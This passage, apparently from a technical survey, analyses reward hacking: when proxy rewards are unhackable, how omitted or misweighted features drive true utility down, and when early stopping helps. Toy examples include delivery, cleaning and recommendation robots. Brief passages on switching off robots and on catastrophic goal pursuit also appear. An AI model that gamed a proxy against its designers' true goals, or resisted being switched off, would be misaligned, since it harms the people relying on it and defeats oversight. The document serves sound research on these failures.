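A proxy that keeps the true reward's ties must give zero to the k tied directions, which leaves n − k directions in which it can vary. If only one is left, the proxy must be a multiple of the true reward. If at least two are left, we can rotate the true reward toward its negative without breaking its ties, and stop at the first new tie. For the cleaning robot, n is 3, one direction for each room. When all rooms are worth the same, tied policies differ by swapping the attic for the bedroom or the bedroom for the kitchen, so k is 2 and the condition fails. When the rooms are worth 1, 1.5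 and 2, no two policies tie, so k is 0 and the condition holds.

Skalse and colleagues state the condition using the number of independent visit-count vectors instead of n. That number is always n + 1, because every policy's visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the policies lie on a surface that does not pass through the origin. Their condition is therefore too lenient by one, which is also why Corollary 3 includes the case of two policies.

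Their own computer search supports the corrected count. It covers an environment with two states, 0 and 1, where the agent chooses its next state at each step. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go to 0, always go to 1, stay put, and switch every time. Only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of these policies come from any reward. One reason is that the visit counts of "go to 0" and "go to 1" sum to 1.5 times those of "stay" plus 0.5 times those of "switch", so the first two policies can't both be better than the other two.

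Here n is 2, so we can draw the four policies as points in a plane and a reward as a direction in it. For each of the six pairs of policies, the directions that make the two tie form one line. The six lines divide the circle of directions into 12 sectors, one for each possible ordering of the policies. Each sector borders two others, so each ordering allows exactly two non-trivial ties.

For example, the ordering "go to 0 < stay < go to 1 < switch" allows a tie between the first two policies. A reward of 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for leaving it, 1 for staying in state 1 and 2 for leaving it gives the four policies values of 1, 1, 3 and 5. The ordering also allows a tie between the last two policies, but not between the middle two. After one tie, k is 1 and the corrected condition rules out a second tie, whereas the condition as published would allow a second non-trivial simplification.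 In the search, setting three policies equal always made the fourth equal too, which agrees with the corrected condition.

### How far the proxy can differ from the true reward

A finite set of policies weakens the claim that almost every proxy is hackable. If the delivery robot can't randomize, a proxy that assigns independent random rewards to the three actions has a one in six chance of ranking them correctly. More generally, when a finite set has no ties under the true reward, every proxy close enough to the true reward is equivalent to it. On an open set, almost any error, however small, creates a misordered pair.

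As a finite set of policies grows, the proxy error it tolerates can shrink quickly. With ten actions, a random proxy has only about a one in 3.6 million chance of ranking them correctly. The tolerance also changes as policies become more similar. Suppose the delivery robot may randomize, but only with probabilities that are multiples of some step, so that a smaller step allows more similar policies. The proxy gives the correct rewards for A and C, 0 and 3, and only its reward for B, whose true reward is 1, varies. The following proxy rewards for B leave the pair unhackable.

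| Step size | Number of policies | Proxy reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 0.1 | 66 | 0.9 to 1.125 |
| 0.01 | 5,151 | 0.99 to about 1.01 |

With a step of 0.1, for example, a proxy reward of 1.2 for B is too high. Leaving the parcel in the rain 80% of the time and keeping it otherwise has a true reward of 0.8 and a proxy reward of 0.96. Handing it over 30% of the time and keeping it otherwise has a reward of 0.9 under both, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. As the step shrinks to zero, the permitted range shrinks to the true value of 1, which is the theorem's conclusion for all stochastic policies.

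The condition on the cleaning robot's proxy also gets stricter as the house grows. A proxy that counts rooms is unhackable only if, for every k, the k + 1 least valuable rooms are together worth at least as much as the k most valuable ones. If the rooms' values are evenly spaced, this means that the rooms in a large house must be almost equally valuable. The most valuable room can be worth at most 3 times as much as the least valuable one in a house with three rooms, 1.4 times as much with 11 rooms, and 1.04 times as much with 101 rooms.

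Theorem 2 guarantees even less than these examples show. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million deterministic policies, and the proxy that the theorem guarantees may differ from the true reward only by giving equal value to policies that were already nearly equal. The construction also starts from the true reward, so it doesn't help a designer who doesn't know that reward. A developer choosing among five trained models is in a better position, because a proxy can be much less accurate and still be unhackable over only five policies. But that developer could also test all five models directly.

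### Infinite sets and neural networks

The theorems for open and finite policy sets don't cover infinite sets that contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues show with three policies that either outcome is possible for such sets. In the delivery robot example, suppose the set contains A and every mixture of B and C. The proxy gives 3 to all the mixtures and 0 to A, while the true reward gives the mixtures between 1 and 3, so the proxy is a simplification. If the set instead contains B and every mixture of A and C, it includes the even mix of A and C, which is better than B in true reward but worse in proxy reward, so the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe their account of infinite sets as incomplete.

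The policies that an optimizer can produce as it increases a single setting also form a set of this kind. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, the true reward along such a set either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. If the proxy rises throughout, the proxy and true reward are unhackable on the set only if the true reward never falls. In the example with plain, padded and thorough answers, as the KL penalty weakens, the two rewards are unhackable on the path that starts from equal probabilities, but hackable on the path that starts from almost always giving the plain answer.

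Neural networks define a far larger family of policies, but it usually contains no open set either. For a language model, each state is the text so far, and each action is the next token (a word or part of a word). With 50,000 possible tokens, a policy for texts of only five tokens takes about 3 × 10²³ independent numbers to specify, far more than any network has parameters. A smooth map can't fill an open set in a space with more dimensions than the one it maps from, so the impossibility theorem doesn't cover the policies of such a network.

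Trained language models also have a simpler structure than their parameter counts suggest. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged models' logits (the scores a model converts into token probabilities) for many prompts and responses in matrices. They found that for a wide range of modern models these matrices have low approximate rank, meaning that combinations of a few patterns reproduce them closely. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. This is evidence about individual models, so it doesn't settle which policies further training could reach.

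A proxy can still be hackable when the theorem doesn't apply. Part of the gradient argument in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* still works if we replace action probabilities with network parameters. A proxy and a true reward can be an unhackable pair only if the gradients of their expected values point in the same direction at every parameter setting where both gradients are nonzero. In a network with a billion parameters, this condition imposes almost a billion equations at every such setting.

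This much follows from calculus if the expected rewards are smooth in the parameters. It suggests but does not prove that proxies for neural policies will usually fail the condition. The rest of the original proof may not carry over, because it requires policies with equal value to form a connected set, and a network's equal-value policies may not.

A network's limits can also make a proxy unhackable. Suppose a delivery robot can't tell fragile parcels from sturdy ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Leaving a parcel on the doorstep has a true reward of 4 if it is sturdy and −2 if it is fragile, while handing it over is always worth 3. Consider a proxy that gives 1 for the doorstep and 3 for handing over. Its doorstep reward is wrong for each kind of parcel but right on average, so it ranks every policy available to this robot correctly. A robot that could recognize sturdy parcels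 and leave only those on the doorstep would raise the average true reward from 3 to 3.5 but lower the average proxy reward from 3 to 2, so the proxy is hackable for that robot. A developer who relies on such a limit would have to check the proxy again whenever the network improves.

Computers store parameters with limited precision, so a network has a finite number of possible settings. Theorem 2 therefore applies as long as the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. But because there are so many settings so close together, the proxy it guarantees could be practically indistinguishable from the true reward.

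### Errors in a world model

Finite policy sets lack this guarantee when the reward is correct but the agent's world model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves this with an example of two states and two actions, where one action in each state earns 1 and the other earns 0. The set contains three policies. The first always takes the rewarded action, the second never does, and the third takes it only in the first state. Under any world model, the first policy earns the maximum of 1/(1 − γ) and the second earns 0. The third earns something in between, because the agent is equally likely to start in either state. The three policies therefore have the same order under every world model, so there is no unexploitable pair of world models that isn't equivalent.

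The paper introduces this example by saying that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", which makes it sound more alarming than it is. No world model in this example can mislead the agent about which policy is better. The example shows that a different but harmless world model isn't guaranteed to exist, but it doesn't show that errors in world models are usually dangerous on finite sets. Exploitation can still occur on finite sets, as it would for the machine that can break if the careful and careless policies were the only two.

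The rotation proof fails here because transition probabilities are less flexible than rewards. A designer can negate any reward, which reverses every preference. Transition probabilities cannot be negated because they must be non-negative and add up to one, so there may be no world model that reverses a given preference. It is an open question whether some condition on the task and the policy set would restore the guarantee, though the paper suggests that a simple one is unlikely to exist.

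### Comparing only the reference policy and the proxy's optimum

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduce the set to two policies: a reference policy, such as one already in use, and the policy that maximizes the proxy. They change the proxy until it ranks these two correctly. In their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, they find the optimal policy for the current proxy, ask people to compare that policy's runs with the reference policy's, and use the answers to fit a correction to the proxy. They then repeat the process with the corrected proxy.

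Their Theorem 4.3 states that if the optimal policy is the same in two consecutive rounds, its expected true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. The repaired proxy and the true reward are therefore unhackable on the set of these two policies (Corollary 4.4).

The proof uses the *regret* of a run, which is the discounted sum of how much worse each action was than the best one available. If the optimal policy hasn't changed since the previous round, people have already compared its runs with those of the reference policy. The optimal policy's runs have no regret under the repaired proxy, so none of them is worse than any run of the reference policy. The proxy matches people's answers to these comparisons, so none is worse under the true reward either. Averaging over the runs gives the theorem.

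This requires strong assumptions. People must judge runs by their regret without making mistakes and compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other, and the repaired proxy must fit all their answers. The experiments didn't meet these conditions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated people's answers with random noise, and they based the answers on total reward because regret was too hard to compute. Their method still produced policies that outperformed the reference policy in all four test environments, which involved pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses, highway traffic and a small grid world where the agent waters tomatoes.

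The resulting policy can still be far from the best one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a small environment in which the first correction leads to an option better than the reference policy's choice but not optimal. The proxy already ranks these two options correctly, so later comparisons don't change it, and nobody compares the new option with the best one.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the policies that training passes through or that a longer run might reach. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimized the repaired proxies for longer, true performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments, but eventually got worse in the insulin environment.

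## Does a proxy that leaves something out drive true utility to its lowest value?

Misordering two policies can cause a loss of any size, so a proxy's hackability doesn't determine how bad its optimum is. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimizing any proxy that omits some of the things people care about can eventually push true utility below any given level.

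### Omitted features fall to their lower bounds

The model uses states of the world instead of policies or visit counts. A state is a list of numbers, one for each feature that contributes to true utility. True utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every feature. A state is feasible if each feature i is at least its lower bound bᵢ and the cost function C is at most zero. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every feature, and it represents the limited resources that force tradeoffs between features.

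The proxy depends on only some of the features and is continuous and strictly increasing in those. An optimizer, which the paper calls a robot, moves the state along a continuous path of feasible states so that proxy utility approaches its highest feasible value. The path is otherwise unrestricted.

By Theorem 1, if the path converges, every omitted feature ends at its lower bound. Suppose one ended above it. Lowering that feature slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, and the robot could use those resources to raise one of the proxy's features. The new state would be feasible and have higher proxy utility, so the final state can't have maximized the proxy.

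This is why optimizing the proxy in Neth's example from the introduction (true utility x + y, proxy x, resource limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20) drives y to its lower bound of 0 and x to about 4.25.

Pushing an omitted feature to its lower bound isn't necessarily harmful. Neth changes the limit to 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true utility to x + 2y, so that x uses more of the limit than y and adds less to utility. The best feasible state then has x = 0, its lower bound, and maximizing a proxy that counts only y reaches that state.

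### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 says when omission is certain to be costly. Call optimization *u-costly* if true utility eventually stays at or below u as proxy utility converges to its highest value. (If proxy utility only comes close to that value again and again, true utility must keep returning to u or below.) The theorem states that the following two conditions are equivalent:

1. For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
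2. For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one feature, and every omitted feature k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the lower bound of k is below B.

A set of this kind is compact if it is closed and bounded. The first condition leaves out the lower bounds, so it means going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either needs more resources than are available or is worse than u. Neth restates the second condition with "some" omitted feature instead of "every", a weaker claim than the one Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove.

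The proof that compactness leads to unlimited losses extends the argument for Theorem 1. For any fixed u, with the lower bound on k removed, the set of affordable states with true utility of at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy utility, P. Any affordable state with proxy utility above P must therefore have true utility below u. Lowering k a little from the state at P and spending the freed resources on a feature the proxy counts produces such a state. If the lower bound on k is low enough to allow this state, the robot will eventually push proxy utility above P, and true utility will fall below u.

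In Neth's example, if the lower bound on y is a very negative number b, maximizing x gives a true utility of about b + 4.3. For u = −100, B in the theorem is therefore about −104.3.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The sets in Theorem 2 are compact if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each feature, marginal costs stay above some positive number, and each feature's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the feature grows. These conditions are not necessary. In Neth's example, the marginal cost of x approaches zero as x falls, but the sets are still compact.

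Without diminishing returns, an incomplete proxy may be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Every unit moved from x to y adds 1 to true utility, so the proxy and true utility rise together, however low the bound on x. But if the proxy were x, every unit moved from y to x would reduce true utility by 1, and the loss could grow indefinitely. When compactness fails, the theorem implies only that its guarantee of harm doesn't hold for some incomplete proxy.

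### The recommendation simulation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content-recommendation system. True utility is the sum of four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The model represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the features' squares at 100. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, and the proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly, ending below its starting value. It also ends below its starting value with every other pair of features as the proxy.

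Suppose, for example, that the proxy's two features, ad revenue and engagement quality, start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a true utility of 16. Shifting resources evenly from the second pair to the first raises true utility to 20, when all four features equal 5. Shifting more lowers it to about 14.1, when the proxy's features are about 7.1 each and the others are 0.

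The paper attributes the eventual loss to Theorem 2, but the example doesn't quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Because the square of a negative number is positive, pushing well-being below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them. The robot would therefore leave the omitted features at 0 even if their lower bounds were far below 0, and true utility would still end at about 14.1. The simulation shows that true utility can rise and then fall, but not that it can fall without limit.

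### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is too weak to establish that a proxy does harm. The theorem covers what would happen if some lower bound were low enough, but the actual bound may be higher. In the example, maximizing x lowers true utility from a start at x = y = 3, where it is 6, but raises it from x = y = 2, where it is 4, because y can't fall below 0. Maximizing x would lower true utility from the second start only if the bound on y were below about −0.26.

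True utility can still fall during optimization. The state x = y = 2 uses only 8 of the 20 units of resources. A robot that used the other 12 before changing y would raise x to 4 and true utility to 6. It would then trade y for more x, which would lower true utility to 4.25. This drop is overoptimization, even though the final state is better than the starting one.

Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true utility function that is bounded below. If utility never falls below some number m, then every affordable state is worth at least m. The set of these states is unbounded, since lowering a feature never makes a state unaffordable, so it isn't compact. Neth's example replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states exactly as x + y does. Maximizing x from x = y = 3 still lowers true utility, from about 0.998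 to 0.986, but compactness no longer holds.

Theorem 2 is still correct. It is about unlimited losses, so it has to exclude bounded utility functions, which no proxy can push below their bound. But people who worry about bad proxies usually worry about limited losses too, and compactness is the wrong test for those.

### Two replacement conditions

Neth proposes two other conditions. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, the proxy's optimum has all omitted features at their lower bounds, so it can't maximize true utility.

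The original example satisfies Minimal Balance, since its best state is x = y ≈ 3.32. But the condition implies only that maximizing the proxy does not maximize true utility, and the shortfall may be tiny. If true utility were x + 0.1y, the best state would have y at about 0.86, which satisfies the condition, but maximizing x alone would lose only about 0.5% of the attainable utility.

*Actual Balance* guarantees that the proxy's optimum is worse than the starting state. It requires that some omitted feature starts above its lower bound, and that the starting state is better than every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound. The guarantee follows because the proxy's optimum is one of those states. In the example, the best state with y = 0 is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the start worth 6 and fails for the start worth 4. The proxy's optimum is in fact worse than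 the first start but not the second.

The match is unsurprising with only two features, because the best state with y = 0 is then the proxy's optimum, so checking Actual Balance amounts to checking whether the proxy does harm. With more features, the condition is stricter than it needs to be. In the recommendation example with lower bounds of 0, the best state without any community well-being has the other three features at about 5.8 each, for a total of 17.3, and so does the best state without any diversity. The start worth 16 therefore fails Actual Balance, although optimizing the proxy lowers true utility from 16 to 14.1.

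Actual Balance is still useful because people may be able to judge whether it holds without knowing the whole utility function. They need to decide whether any feasible amount of everything else could make up for losing, say, all community well-being. Neth proves that Actual Balance depends only on how true utility ranks the states, and that Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Both conditions hold in the bounded version of the example.

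Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the shortfall in true utility from the best feasible state, about 2.4 in the example. *Actual proxy loss* is the shortfall from the starting state, which is 1.75 when the start is x = y = 3 and −0.25 when it is x = y = 2. Finding and maximizing the true utility function is worthwhile if doing so uses up less utility than the ideal proxy loss. Neither measure depends on how quickly the robot reaches the proxy's optimum, and Neth acknowledges that the results cover only the long run.

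*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also assumes that the status quo is worth protecting, but it measures what a proxy lacks in bits of information instead of missing features. True reward always lies between −1 and 1, so the argument doesn't rely on unlimited losses. The paper assumes that competently pursuing a randomly chosen goal is usually far worse than acting incompetently. For example, a robot with an untrained control network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but benign, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The paper then proves that, under its conditions, a very capable agent does catastrophically badly unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. An agent with suitably limited capabilities avoids the catastrophe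 and does some good.

### Features that support each other

Theorem 1 and both of Neth's conditions require that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources for the proxy. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer objected that the paper relies heavily on its assumptions of strict increase but barely discusses them. The reviewer also thought Theorem 2 nearly restated its own condition. The meta-review nevertheless favoured the paper for turning "accepted lore" into theorems.

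In practice, improving a feature that the proxy omits may also raise the proxy. For example, a site with a miserable community may find it harder to sell advertising. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that economists who study agents with several tasks allow for effort on one task to make effort on another harder or easier.

Suppose that in Neth's example, each unit of y offsets half a unit of x, so the constraint becomes 2^(x − y/2) + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing x alone now gives x ≈ 5.1 and y ≈ 2.7. The robot keeps y well above its lower bound because lowering it further would reduce x. True utility is about 7.8 out of a possible 8.4, so most of the harm is gone even though the proxy still omits y.

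### Holding features constant or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the robot keep every omitted feature at its current value. If the proxy is the true utility function with those values filled in, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But the robot would have to avoid affecting many features that nobody has listed. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that keeping features constant may itself be harmful. For example, the robot would have to keep cutting back a growing tree if the tree's height isn't in the proxy.

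The other remedy is for a person to replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot can be wasteful, because the robot might destroy a large amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. The safest response is then to switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which reduces an omitted feature only to free resources for the proxy. They also assume that U is concave and C convex. Under these assumptions, if the proxy consists of the features with the strictly highest sensitivities, any small efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility (Theorem 3).

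For example, at x = 4 and y = 2, Neth's resource limit has been reached, and giving up a little x allows four times as much y. The proxy should therefore be y. An efficient robot then trades x for y, and true utility rises from 6 to 6.64, where both features are about 3.32 and equally sensitive. The person has to step in at that point, because optimizing y further would lower true utility to 4.25. The robot must also work slowly enough for people to react, and must not obstruct them.

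Combining the remedies gives the strongest guarantee. If the proxy always contains the most sensitive and the least sensitive features, and the robot holds all other features constant, the process converges to the best feasible state.

Neth and the reviewer who raised the example of the tree both object that finding the sensitivities requires knowing true utility, in which case nobody would need a proxy. The objection is slightly too harsh, since people can sometimes tell which feature most needs attention without being able to write down their whole utility function. But they would have to judge this correctly at every interval, including for features that are hard to measure.

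### Proxies that include everything but weigh it wrongly

Adding the missing features to the proxy doesn't remove the problem if their weights are wrong. Cross and colleagues define a *tradeoff proxy* as any continuous function that strictly increases in all the features that true utility depends on. It can differ from true utility only in how much of one feature makes up for a loss of another.

Their Theorem 6.1 applies when the set of feasible feature values is bounded. It concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the states in which no feature can increase without another decreasing. For any level u below the best attainable utility, the theorem states that some tradeoff proxy leads every sufficiently powerful optimizer to an expected true utility of at most u in the limit if and only if some state on the frontier is worth at most u. (The frontier here includes limits of feasible states.)

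A tradeoff proxy increases in every feature, so its maximum must be on the frontier. Conversely, for any state on the frontier, no other feasible state is at least as good in every feature, so the region above and to the right of it contains no other feasible states. Cross and colleagues construct a surface that bends around the edge of this region and touches the feasible set only at the chosen state. They then build an increasing function that is constant along the surface and has its unique feasible maximum at that state.

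In Neth's example, the frontier is the curve 2ˣ + 2ʸ = 20, and its two endpoints are its worst states, each worth 4.25. The proxy x + 0.05y includes both features, but its optimum is still the endpoint y = 0, the same as for the proxy x. The less extreme proxy x + 0.5y gives y half its proper weight, and its optimum is worth about 6.47, less than 3% below the maximum.

Even a very small weight on y can prevent a large loss of true utility when y's lower bound is low. If y could fall to −100, maximizing x alone would take true utility to about −96. Maximizing x + 0.05y would stop at y ≈ −0.07, with a true utility of about 4.2, because reducing y further would free too few resources to raise the proxy. Theorem 6.1 still guarantees that some tradeoff proxy ends at y = −100, but if that proxy is a weighted sum, its weight on y must be less than about 4 × 10⁻³² times its weight on x. Like Cross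 and colleagues' other results, the theorem shows that a bad proxy exists, not that training is likely to find it.

Their Corollary 6.1 gives the condition under which a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state. For a given feasible set, this happens for some true utility function and some tradeoff proxy if and only if the set or its boundary contains a state that, compared with any other state, is higher in at least one feature and lower in at least one other. Neth's example has no such state, since x = y = 0 is worse than every other state and no increasing proxy would lead there.

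Maximizing a proxy can drive true utility to its lowest value if the feasible set is a long, thin rhombus, such as one with corners at (0, 4), (3, 3), (4, 0) and (1, 1). If true utility is x + 5y, the corners are worth 20, 18, 4 and 6. The proxy 5x + y has its maximum at (4, 0), the worst state in the rhombus. Cross and colleagues consider feasible sets of this shape possible but not very natural, and they say the same of sets that rule out even partial catastrophes. In their example of a partial catastrophe, an agent that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it would sacrifice satisfaction completely if it maximized certain proxies that increase in both.

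### Does finite evaluation make reward hacking inevitable?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues more broadly that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium" that follows, whatever the training method, from axioms no alignment researcher would deny. Its model adapts 1991 work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift effort toward the ones their employer can measure.

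An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers only K. Quality in each dimension depends only on the effort spent there, with diminishing returns. The designer values dimension i at wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards each dimension it covers at some positive rate rᵢ. The agent acts as if its weights were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension the evaluation covers;
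- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension it doesn't cover.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Under Proposition 1, the agent puts too little effort into the uncovered dimensions, and total value is lower than under the best allocation. This follows because the uncovered dimensions have the lowest ratio of the agent's weight to the designer's.

For example, suppose the evaluation covers tone but not accuracy, and the designer values them equally. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, both weights and the reward for tone are 1, and λ is 0.5. With an effort budget of 1, the agent spends 0.8 on tone and 0.2 on accuracy. Total quality is 1.34, about 5% less than the 1.41 from an even split.

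This loss is measured against the best allocation, not against the agent's performance before training. An agent that split half the budget evenly would reach only 1.00. If training doubles the effort an agent can usefully apply, its work may be much better overall than before, even though it neglects accuracy. Calling this outcome reward hacking makes the term cover any imperfect allocation of effort.

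Finiteness matters less to the proof than the title suggests. Wang and Huang's axiom requires only that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does. A single score equal to the designer's own total satisfies the axiom, because the score has one dimension and quality has two, but an agent that maximizes this score chooses the best allocation. The result depends on a further assumption, built into the weights above, that the evaluation gives some dimensions no credit. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that a single score loses most of the information about quality. It does, but the designer's objective is also a single number, so the lost information need not matter. If a score credits every dimension but weights them imperfectly, it is a tradeoff proxy, and the damage depends on how wrong its weights are.

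The assumption that effort in one dimension never improves another also matters. For example, effort spent on careful reasoning might improve both the tone and the accuracy of an answer. Wang and Huang accept that links between dimensions would reduce the distortion, but argue that some distortion would remain unless the links were perfect.

Proposition 2 concerns agents that use tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds one dimension of quality and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools add one each, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair adds a dimension, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Coverage therefore falls toward zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation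 grows as fast as the number of pairs.

Falling coverage doesn't imply Wang and Huang's conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without bound. In the example above, suppose the evaluation still covers only tone while the number of equally valued dimensions rises from 2 to 100. Coverage drops from 50% to 1%, but the loss shrinks from about 5% to 0.5%, because tone is now a small part of the whole and the agent treats the other 99 dimensions alike. The loss would grow if the reward for tone increased along with the number of dimensions, but the axioms don't require that. For future work, Wang and Huang propose testing their prediction by giving the same model more tools and measuring quality in dimensions that the evaluation leaves out.

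## How often does true reward fall as a proxy is optimized, and can stopping early prevent it?

A proxy with a bad optimum can still be useful if optimization stops early enough. Karwowski and colleagues therefore study the whole path from a random policy to the proxy's optimum. They explain why true reward can rise and then fall, measure how often this happens in small simulated environments, and derive a rule for when to stop.

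### Why true reward can rise and then fall

In the polytope of visit counts, each reward corresponds to the direction in which expected reward increases fastest. To compare two rewards, Karwowski and colleagues project both onto the space in which the polytope lies and measure the angle between the projections. Projecting removes the parts of a reward that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

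Suppose an optimizer uses steepest ascent, which always moves the visit counts in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest.

1. Inside the polytope every direction is available, so the path runs parallel to the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, true reward rises too.
2. The path eventually reaches a face of the polytope, for example because the probability of some action has dropped to zero. It then turns and follows the part of the proxy's direction that lies along the face. True reward may keep rising or start to fall.
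3. The path turns again at each further face until the proxy can't rise any more, and every turn brings the same risk.

True reward can fall along a face only if the angle between the true and proxy rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the face's normal (the direction perpendicular to the face). When the proxy is nearly perpendicular to a face, only a small component of it lies along the face, so even a small disagreement between the rewards can make true reward fall there.

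According to Proposition 3 of the paper, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases from one segment of the path to the next. Later segments therefore tend to be closer to perpendicular to the proxy, so true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the delivery robot has a worse proxy than before, one that pays most for leaving the parcel in the rain.

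| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep the parcel | 0 | 0 |
| B: leave it out in the rain | 1 | 4 |
| C: hand it to the customer | 3 | 3 |

With a single decision among three actions, the visit counts are the action probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle. Projecting a reward onto it means subtracting the reward's average over the actions. The angle between the two projected rewards is about 55°.

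The robot starts by choosing each action a third of the time, which gives a true reward of 1.33. Steepest ascent first moves probability from A to B and C in a ratio of 5 to 2. When A's probability reaches zero, the robot chooses B 57% of the time and C 43% of the time, and its true reward has risen to 1.86. On this edge between B and C, the only way to raise the proxy is to move probability from C to B. The robot ends up always choosing B, which leaves every parcel in the rain and gives a true reward of 1, less than at the start.

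The angle between this proxy and the normal to that edge is about 14°, so any true reward within 14° of the proxy would have risen throughout. A larger angle makes a fall possible but not certain. Suppose the customer would rather have a wet parcel than answer the door, and the true rewards are 0, 3 and 1. This reward is 27° from the proxy but still rises along the edge, from 2.14 to 3.

Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two states, two actions and two proxies. One proxy lies halfway between the true reward and the other proxy. Optimizing the more distant proxy leads to a different corner of the polytope, and true reward falls on the way there.

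### How often true reward fell

To estimate how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated environments of several kinds:

- grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, with rewards either drawn at random for every cell or set to zero along one random path;
- grids with a cliff along one side, where the agent may slip and fall;
- environments with random transitions and up to 512 states;
- trees in which half of the final branches end the run and the other half lead back to the root.

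In each environment they drew two random rewards, R₀ and R₁, and set a random share of their values to zero. R₀ was the true reward. The ten proxies were blends, (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁ with t between 0 and 1, so they ranged from close copies of R₀ to an unrelated reward.

They varied the strength of optimization in two ways. The first, entropy regularization, adds α times the entropy (randomness) of the agent's action probabilities to the proxy reward in each state. The second, a Boltzmann policy, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected proxy reward of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. With either method, reducing α from a large value to a small one moves the policy from nearly random to nearly optimal for the proxy.

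These methods only approximate steepest ascent. For the delivery robot, they give identical policies. The true reward peaks at about 1.62, near α = 2, and then falls toward 1. The peak is lower than 1.86 because the path starts to bend toward B before the robot has given up A completely.

True reward fell in 19.3% of the experiment's 30,400 data points. Karwowski and colleagues measured the fall as the highest true reward at any optimization strength minus the true reward at full strength, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The delivery robot's fall is about 0.21 on this scale. The 19.3% includes any fall above zero, and most falls were small. In follow-up tests on environments with random transitions, the fitted trends imply an average fall of less than 0.03, including runs with no fall.

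The follow-up tests also support the geometric account. When the proxy was further from the true reward, falls began earlier and were larger (distance and size had a correlation of 0.29). Agents that gave less weight to future rewards had slightly smaller falls. The number of states made no significant difference. The paper calls the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but the correlation is only −0.06, so the number of actions explains less than 1% of the variation.

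### Hackable pairs and harmful paths

Nearly all of these proxies were hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, yet true reward fell in fewer than one in five cases. In the delivery robot's triangle, some directions raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but steepest ascent doesn't start in any of them, because its first step is parallel to the proxy. It moves in such a direction only when an edge forces it to turn. An optimizer that started elsewhere or moved differently might do so sooner, and a guarantee for the steepest-ascent path doesn't cover it.

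Marklund and colleagues note that we can't infer from hackability whether the resulting policy is harmful. We also can't infer it from a fall in true reward from its peak, since a policy can be well past that peak and still be much better than the one training started from.

### What random rewards can show

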